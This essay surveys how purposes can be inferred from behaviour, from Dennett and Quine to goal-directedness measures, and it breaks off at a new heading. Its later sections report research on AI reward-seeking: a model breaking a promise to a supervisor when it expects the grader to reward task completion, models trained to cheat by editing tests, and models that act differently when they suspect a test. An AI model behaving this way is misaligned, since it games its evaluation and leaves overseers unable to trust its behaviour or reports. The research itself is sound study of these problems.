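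Some arrangements of cells crawl across the grid, and others destroy them. In principle, an engineer could combine enough of these arrangements to build a working computer. Dennett quotes an estimate of ten trillion cells for one version, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide and look from a distance like a hazy galaxy. Suppose the computer is playing chess against itself. An observer who guesses this, and works out which arrangements stand for which moves, can predict the next arrangement by finding White's best move. An observer who doesn't would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

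The processing in this galaxy is nothing like a human player's, but anyone who knows chess and has found the code can still see its purpose. Finding the code could be very hard, though. Dennett thinks the galaxy would mean almost nothing to someone who had no idea that such a thing could exist.

*The intentional stance* also describes a Martian who knows all of physics but has never heard of beliefs or desires. An Earthling predicts that a person who has stopped to buy a bottle will get back into the car and drive to a certain house. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and every near-collision on the way. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who has made no mistake in the physics but has missed a pattern in the person's behaviour.

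Astrologers also see patterns in events. Dennett replies that people have got rich by selling astrology, but never by betting on its predictions. When people use beliefs and desires to predict what others will do, they are regularly right.

However, the same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella in slightly different ways. Each makes some wrong predictions and dismisses them as noise, and in the long run they predict equally well. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ more than this, because Brown and Jones may disagree about what Ella will do next, perhaps even about whether she will kill herself. He concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real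 beliefs.

### Infants and detours

People start reading purposes from movement before they can talk. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a film in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a larger circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then showed two new films without the block. In one, the small circle jumped as before. In the other, it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen that movement many times. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants in a comparison group, who had first watched the circle jump when the block was not in its path, did not look longer at the jump afterwards.

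Gergely and Csibra inferred that infants expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient route that the obstacles allow. The agent needed to jump while the block was in its way, but not after the block was removed. In the comparison group, the agent jumped without ever needing to, so the infants had no reason to expect efficiency.

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports a later test of this effect. Researchers showed 24 twelve-month-olds a figure trying to reach an object. A helper removed the obstacle in its path, and the figure then went either straight to the object or by a needless detour. The infants looked at the detour for 17.32 seconds on average, longer than at the direct route, though individual infants varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.54 seconds. The Bayes factor was 323.59, meaning the results were over 300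 times as probable if infants look longer at inefficient actions than if they don't. The same project found no sign that infants of this age understand helping as an attempt to make another agent better off, so they may read simple goals well before more complicated ones.

Younger infants can do some of this. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, nine-month-olds watched an agent go round a wall to reach an object, and then expected the agent to keep approaching that object when a new one appeared. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011) found in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* that four-month-olds' pupils widened when someone fed another person in an irrational way, but only if the scene gave plenty of context.

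Not every result of this kind has held up. In 2002, Gergely and two colleagues reported that fourteen-month-olds copied an adult's odd action only if the adult had freely chosen it, and concluded that the infants were judging whether the action was rational. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and got the opposite pattern. They think the infants were just distracted. Their experiment tested imitation and doesn't refute the detour results, but looking times could also have simpler explanations than a grasp of goals.

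Even on the generous interpretation, the circle in the film had no goal, because an animator decided where it went. The experiments show that people readily find purposes in things with no face, limbs or voice by comparing a path with its obstacles, but not that people are right to do so. The infants could also see both the block and the destination, an advantage that interpreters of AI often lack.

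### Agents and devices

Researchers have tried to replace the infant's impression of efficiency with a calculation. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a method that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. On the "device" explanation, the system just follows a rule that connects inputs to outputs. On the "agent" explanation, it has a goal and usually takes the action that serves the goal best, with an occasional random one. The method calculates the probability that the system is better described as an agent than as a device. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

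Suppose a robot makes ten moves, and the agent explanation gave each a probability of 0.9 in advance, while the device explanation gave each 0.5. Each move is then 1.8 times as probable on the agent explanation, and the whole sequence is about 357 times as probable (1.8¹⁰). This may not be enough, because the method also gives simpler goals a higher starting probability. Under a rule of this kind, each extra binary digit in a description halves its starting probability. If the robot's goal takes ten more digits to describe than the device's rule, the agent explanation starts about a thousand times less probable, and after ten moves the device explanation is still about three times as probable. Two more such moves would make the agent explanation more probable.

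This arithmetic captures much of what Dennett meant by a real pattern. Attributing goals to a system has to simplify the prediction of its behaviour more than it complicates the description of the system.

Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They generate one set of behaviours at random and another by choosing random rewards and finding behaviour that earns nearly as much reward as possible. They define a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is more likely to come from the second set. In small artificial environments, the behaviours that scored high on this measure tended to keep options open and avoid staying in one place. They also adapted the idea to Meta's language model Llama 2, training a classifier to tell whether a copy of the model had learned from every token in its training text or only from a few. But the classifier used the model's internal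 activity, and how often a model receives feedback is very different from its purpose.

### A mouse in numbers

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In the paper's running example, a mouse sits in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The goal being tested is getting the cheese, scored as +1 if the mouse succeeds and −1 if it fails.

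A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues compare its behaviour with models of every level of success a mouse could reach, not only with a perfect cheese-seeker. The model for each level achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible (entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name). For a single choice, the model picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the value of the outcome and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. If β is 0, the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect cheese-seeking.

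The β that best predicts the real mouse is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This gives a weight of 2 to moving towards the cheese and a weight of ½ to moving away. The ratio is four to one, so the model mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, as the real one does.

A good prediction gives a high probability to what actually happens, and the score uses the logarithm of that probability. For the model mouse, the average is

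0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Someone who guessed at random would give each direction a probability of ½, and would average ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between them:

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. For a series of decisions, the formula adds up the improvement over chance at each one.

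MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged. This matters because such values have no natural unit. An older method would count the same mouse as more goal-directed if the values were written as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse cannot be pursuing an outcome that its movements don't influence, however devoted it may look.

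A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. Such a mouse is plainly responding to the cheese, not missing it by accident, but a positive score seems odd for a measure of wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

If the interpreter does not know what the goal might be, the method can try a whole family of goals and keep the one that predicts best. Their example is a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. One could also score Lucie's system twice, once on the assumption that it aims to flag defaults and once on the assumption that it aims to flag costly ones. The scores could separate the two aims only if the records included applicants about whom the aims disagree. (Researchers have also proved that the same behaviour often fits many goals.)

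The small size of the experiments limits what they show. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms on simple problems whose possible situations and actions are easy to list. Nobody can list them for a language model that might produce any text.

### From a method to a theory of belief

Interpretivism goes further than the intentional stance, which is a method of prediction, because it is a theory about what beliefs and desires are. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), describe it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if, and only if, the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. By this test, people have beliefs, desires and intentions, but apples do not.

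In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of belief. On the first, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus. There is an objective fact inside the person, and observers can only make educated guesses about it. On the second, it is like asking whether someone has style or talent, which seems to depend much more on the interpreter. Dennett takes a position between the two, which he calls "mild realism" in *Real Patterns*.

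If interpretivism is true, a system that behaved in every possible situation as though it wanted to win at chess would want to win, and no discovery about its circuits could show otherwise. Many philosophers reject this. One well-known reason is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored replies.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretivism to cases in which a language model refers to something new, which a photocopier could not do. They argue that this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing the model's machinery. For an interpretivist, this is direct evidence that the model has them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that ordinary people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives some reason to think the models have them, though further evidence could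 overturn it. The paper urges greater caution about consciousness.

One can use the interpretivist's test for belief without accepting interpretivism. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that language models have at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

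The term "quasi-belief" is useful when we don't need to settle the nature of the mind. An engineer, for example, may need to know only whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Windows or Linux. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, uses the term to say that Claude, Anthropic's language model, seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare. But Congdon complains that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have, since even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have them. Chalmers accepts that they are easy to have. He defined the term to leave the nature of the mind open, so this is not a flaw, but it does mean that finding quasi-beliefs in a system is only a modest discovery.

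### Are language models stable enough?

Beliefs and intentions have to last long enough, and fit together well enough, to explain what someone does, so a single action is not enough to show that someone has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a definition of desire and belief from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be inclined to do what would help to achieve it if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be inclined to do what would help to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* finds that almost all the theories it considers allow "language agents", which are systems built around language models, to have beliefs and desires.

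In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they regard it as an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

A pure language model produces only text, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control robot arms, and others play games in text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had played the responder. Playing the responder did not change a later version's offers, but that version asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. The models were adjusting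 to experience, although the same behaviour might be expected if the earlier rounds just changed the text they were continuing.

Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a plan and follow it. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that the bug is in a certain file and intending to fix it.

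Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. A user's prompt sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The source of the goal seems the least important, because employees also pursue goals that others give them. The lack of memory limits how long an agent's beliefs can last, but someone with severe amnesia can still intend to open a door. The patchwork is more troubling because it threatens the coherence that makes interpretation possible.

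They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Small changes in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to interpret its behaviour as the pursuit of one goal by many means. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poems another wrote in a different conversation. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is lying to some of them.

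The first reply fits Chalmers's view that people talk to an entity tied to a particular conversation, but it helps only if behaviour within each conversation is stable. The second reply, that the model is lying, could be used to defend almost any interpretation. Dennett warns about a similar move in Ella's case, when someone defends a failed prediction by saying that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. The lying hypothesis is useful only if it predicts when the model will lie and what it will say.

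Chalmers thinks that perfect consistency is unnecessary. If a model behaves consistently in many areas, an interpreter can attribute quasi-beliefs to it in those areas and none where its behaviour is chaotic. This seems right for practical purposes, but experiments are needed to find out how large the consistent areas are. Goldstein and Levinstein propose an experiment to test whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes.

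### The thermostat problem

According to the intentional stance, a thermostat closes a switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. Jonathan Bennett discusses this example of Dennett's in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. If the stance lets us attribute beliefs to a thermostat, it may let us attribute them to anything. DeVita similarly argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

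*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes the worry more pressing by showing mathematically that every system's behaviour can be interpreted as the best way to reach some goal in some imagined environment. The paper calls such an interpretation permissible, though it may be trivial. For instance, if a goal will come about whatever a system does, then anything it does achieves the goal perfectly.

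Dennett replies that an interpretation has to do better than its rivals. He considered the idea that a lectern is a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we can predict that without giving it beliefs or desires. The design stance is just as good for a thermostat, because "it turns the heating on below 65 degrees" predicts everything that attributing beliefs and desires would, and is shorter. But someone playing against a chess computer has no practical way to predict its moves without attributing goals to it.

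Bennett calls his more exact version of the requirement the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, so explaining them by the goal of finding food captures something that the mechanisms leave out. A single mechanism explains all of a simple thermostat's switching, so citing a goal adds nothing to the explanation. If a heating system also shut the windows, ordered fuel and phoned for repairs, there would be more reason to say it wants a warm house.

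The formal measures differ on this point. Maximum entropy goal-directedness rules out trivial goals, because a system scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. But it compares the goal only with random guessing, so a thermostat that always switches correctly between on and off scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Adding up the scores does not solve this, because a chess player who found the best of 30 moves 40 times in a row would score about 136, and the thermostat would pass that total after 200 correct decisions. Orseau and colleagues' method is closer to Dennett's reply, because it compares the goal with a rival rule.

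One might object that the best rival depends on who is looking. The Martian can predict a chess computer from physics alone, without mentioning goals, and it would be strange if the computer had a purpose for us and none for the Martian. Dennett can answer that a short description of the computer exists even if the Martian never uses it. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how much realism Dennett's account supports, and proposes a stricter test that requires a short program to be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. This would help exclude interpretations that fit only because someone has made up a special meaning for every state.

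Imitation could explain why a language model seems to act with purpose, but it doesn't explain why the chess computer does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that when an animal behaves as if it is in pain, nobody supposes that it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. A language model, however, did learn from the words of people who had pains, beliefs and plans. When it writes that it wants to finish a task, it may be pursuing a goal or only writing what such people write.

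The infant experiments suggest a way to test this. Removing the block distinguished a circle that was trying to get somewhere from one that merely jumped. An evaluator could change a coding agent's surroundings so that the usual repair no longer works, and see whether the agent finds another route to the same result. An agent that merely repeated familiar repairs would fail. One that kept succeeding through many unfamiliar changes might still have learned by imitation, but the evaluator could predict its behaviour better from its goal than from a list of what programmers usually do. The evaluator might not know, however, whether that goal was working code or just code that passes the tests.

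## When does behaviour fail to settle the purpose?

Further observation might show whether a coding agent wants working code or only code that passes the tests. But some rival interpretations fit everything an agent does or would ever do, so more observation can't decide between them. Quine used the example of a field linguist to argue that translation has this problem.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

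The linguist has tentatively translated "Gavagai" as "Lo, a rabbit". To test the translation, she asks "Gavagai?" when a rabbit of another colour appears, and again when an owl does, and notes whether the speaker agrees. She also has to work out which words mean "yes" and "no". Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's remarks back to him, since the word he usually answers with is probably "yes". Eventually she finds that he accepts "Gavagai" in the same situations where she would accept "Lo, a rabbit".

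A second linguist suspects that the speaker's people talk only about parts of things, and translates the same word as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". A rabbit's attached ears and feet are present whenever the rabbit is, so every test gives both linguists the same result. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses an obvious remedy. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. But the linguist also has to translate the words for "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's answer fits the second translation too.

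Both linguists know when the speaker will call out "Gavagai", and either of them could use the call to find food, but the tests don't settle which things the word "gavagai" refers to. Quine thought this question had no answer, not even one hidden in the speaker's head. He later extended this to whole sentences, arguing that a linguist could attribute to the speaker either of two complete theories of the world that agree about everything observable but disagree about the rest.

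Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that even after we have chosen a theory of nature, and with it all the physical facts, the rival translations remain. His reply depends on the view that observable behaviour contains all the facts about meaning, which many philosophers reject. Critics also object that if he is right, people don't know whether they themselves mean rabbits or rabbit parts. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008), which discusses the rabbit example, mentions counterexamples from Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor and several attempts to patch the argument.

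Quine accepted that translation works in practice. A linguist chooses "rabbit" because she would find it odd to talk about undetached rabbit parts and assumes the speaker would too.

### One policy, many purposes

A similar problem arises for purposes, and here there is a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. They use three terms:

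- A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every possible situation.
- A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants.
- A planner turns reward functions into policies. It contains all of the agent's rationality, and all of its biases and mistakes.

A perfectly rational planner turns any reward function into the policy that earns the most reward, while a forgetful or impatient one produces a worse policy from the same function. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

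Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Paired with this planner, every reward function fits the behaviour equally well. So unless the observer assumes something about the planner, no behaviour can rule out any purpose.

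Suppose an agent turns left at every fork. At least three explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go left | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| To go right | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |

The explanations differ in what the agent would do if it wanted something else. If it came to want to go right, the first agent would turn right and the third would still turn left. But an observer can change the agent's surroundings but not its desires. Suppose the observer puts food on the right and the agent now goes right. Perhaps it wants food, perhaps it hates food and always chooses the worst option, or perhaps it wants nothing and follows the rule "go where the food is".

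This would matter to anyone who wanted to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about regret, which is the difference between the best possible outcome and the actual one. Whatever a helper does, the regret is at least half its maximum possible value under some reward function. If the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward functions, the helper can't rule out that one.

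### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the silly hypothesis that an agent hates food and always chooses badly, even though that hypothesis seems needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. An explanation made up of the two therefore can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But at least three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than the policy, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever action the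 policy prescribes and 0 to all others, and its planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The third makes those rewards negative and has the planner choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The true explanation also has an equally simple opposite. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so an agent that wants the opposite and gets everything backwards will behave in exactly the same way. The two explanations differ by a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell which is true.

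For the agent that always turns left, the sensible explanation is no longer than the absurd ones. For people, the sensible explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size for each product. If we instead assume that people want to do exactly what they do, then they never make mistakes and there are no biases to describe.

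Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every reasonable account of what humans want is more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The mirror-image explanation is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture, and only a rather contrived language would avoid it. It also affects Dennett's test for real patterns. If two descriptions of behaviour are almost equally short, the test gives no reason to prefer the one on which the agent gets what it wants.

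### Unfamiliar mistakes

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as a reasonable choice. If a man sets an alarm for six and sleeps until eight, his neighbours will assume that he meant to get up at six and slept late by mistake, because they know how people oversleep.

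Inferring a purpose from behaviour is much harder when the agent's rationality is unlike ours. If a beginner at chess gives away her queen, she has probably overlooked something. If an unfamiliar program does the same, it may have found a way to win twenty moves later, it may have a fault, or its training may have rewarded losing. An interpreter can't tell which of the program's moves are mistakes without knowing what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

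The formula for the mouse and the cheese assumes that errors are random. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic, and that any method that treats repeated errors of the same kind as noise gives misleading results. An agent that misreads the same sign every day will seem to prefer the wrong road. Psychologists have catalogued human biases for decades, but an interpreter may have no such catalogue for a new kind of neural network.

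### The coin at the end of the level

Real observers don't know an agent's whole policy. They have usually seen it in only a limited range of situations, where two ordinary goals may lead to the same behaviour. An early experiment with a small game-playing network is still the standard example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial and error on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward in the game, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

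When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training it had learned to reach the coin reliably, and anyone watching would have said that it wanted the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a later project, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

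Running right and running to the wall are also different goals, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one system seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Before the test, it would have been hard to say whether the agent was looking for a colour or a shape.

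During training, the coin and the end of the level were like the rabbit and its parts, because the agent never met one without the other. But experimenters can move the coin away from the end of the level, whereas nobody can show a speaker an undetached rabbit part without a rabbit. Trainers can also move the coin to shape the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

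The test with the moved coin still relies on an assumption about the agent's competence. An agent that wanted coins but could recognise them only beside a wall would also have run past the moved coin. An agent that believed the coin was always further to the right might have run through the wall as well. "It wants to go right" is the more natural explanation, partly because few people would credit such a small network with beliefs about coins. That explanation would be less natural for a more sophisticated system.

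### Changing what a system believes

Even when an agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour may not reveal its purpose if we don't know its beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet, which she could do out of either of two opposite desires. She has a very strong hand, so she may want his money and think she will probably win. But Bob has been playing very confidently, so she may instead think his hand is even better and want to flatter him by letting him win.

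The obvious test is to let Alice see Bob's cards. If she knows that she will win and still matches the bet, she probably wants the money. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It tests whether a model does what its users and developers want, or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

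The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that presented claims about the grader's and users' preferences as true. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because some models recognise this as a test and choose whatever the evaluator seems to want. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

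A model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore describe a grader whose preferences directly conflict with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. They include only these preferences, never how an AI responds to them, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

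They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The longer paper on the project, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
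|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. An evaluator who saw only the late model that kept its promises 91 per cent of the time might have called it honest. Comparison with the other copy suggests that the model kept them largely because it expected a reward for doing so.

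To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests for their own code. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

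These results are good evidence that the late o3 model's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but they don't show why it cared. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified before it can pursue some other goal. The researchers say their definition covers both. The o3 result also comes from one training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

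### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulty is more fundamental, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case concerns the mouse and the cheese. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for some behaves just like a mouse wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, any movement is a perfect way to reach the hole. One might reply that a mouse can't pursue an outcome it doesn't affect, but they think what counts as affecting an outcome depends on how the modeller describes it.

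Their next argument is about how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, and it may want the cheese itself or just the protein. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. You can always add another condition to a goal, and it is hard to say in general how to tell whether the longer or the shorter description is right.

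Purpose is even harder to infer from behaviour when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the first mouse needs a view about how the second reasons, but that reasoning may depend on the second's view of the first, and the calculations soon become impractical.

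Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

The premise seems right, but the conclusion is too strong. A train's speed also depends on a choice of reference point, since the train is stationary relative to its passengers and moving relative to the platform. Anyone who makes the same choice will get the same answer. Similarly, it can be an objective fact that one stated goal predicts an agent's behaviour better than another, under stated assumptions about how the agent chooses. But we can't expect a single score that needs no such assumptions.

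The argument about fine descriptions is also less damaging than it looks, because experiments can answer many of the questions it raises. For example, we can swap the pieces of cheese to find out whether the mouse would settle for another one. Eventually the questions will draw distinctions that correspond to nothing in the mouse. It may have no attitude towards buffalo mozzarella in particular, in which case there is no precise goal for a measure to miss.

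### What narrows the choice

If Davidson is right that a creature must be largely rational to have thoughts at all, an interpreter has a reason to assume some rationality. That assumption rules out an agent that consistently acts against its own goals. It doesn't rule out an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, since that agent is perfectly rational, or one that wants nothing, since any choice is rational when all the options are equally good.

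An interpreter can also assume too much rationality. If she allows for no mistakes, she has to say that a man who slept until eight and missed his train wanted to miss it. She needs to know roughly how rational the agent is and in what ways it fails, and this is hardest to know when the agent is alien.

David Lewis proposed a constraint on which goals an interpreter should attribute. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which roughly means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. An interpreter should prefer to attribute thoughts about the more natural properties, if the evidence allows. For example, Lewis thought it better to credit people with a desire for a long life than with a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in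 that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

Unlike a preference for the shortest explanation overall, this applies to what the agent wants, not to the planner and reward function together. It counts against the interpretation that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, since a long list of unrelated actions is not a natural thing to want. It may also favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. But it doesn't help us choose between a coin and the end of a level, or between a colour and a shape, because all of these are natural enough.

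The naturalness constraint is also risky when the agent is alien, because naturalness may only reflect what humans find easy to think about. In that case, the constraint will lead interpreters to replace strange goals with familiar ones. If naturalness is instead an objective feature of the world, a very different mind may well pick out the same properties as we do. Højmark and colleagues make a related assumption that any capable model will have concepts of its user, its developer and its grader. Their success with models trained to please a known party somewhat supports this assumption for those three concepts.

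Deliberately changing an agent's situation is the most useful of these remedies, but it depends on the other two. Without assumptions about rationality and goals, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the new situations as much as to the old ones. Once those assumptions are in place, one good test can settle which of two definite goals the agent has. For example, Lucie's lender could enter applicants who are likely to default but whose defaults would cost almost nothing. If the system can recognise such people, its verdicts on them will show which kind of default it is screening for.

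No test of this kind can separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, but this need not trouble an interpreter, because the two translations lead to the same expectations. A more worrying pair is a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it only as a means to something else. They would behave differently once they believed that no grader could affect them any longer, but an experimenter would have to make them believe this, and a capable model may suspect that it is still being tested.

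## Does understanding an AI require looking inside it?

A developer who suspects that a model behaves well only because it expects to be tested could examine the network instead of the behavior. Developers can read every weight and activation in their own models, change a few, and run the model again, while nobody can record every neuron in a person's brain. The question of whether such facts have any bearing on what a system believes or wants predates these models.

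### Everything about Karl

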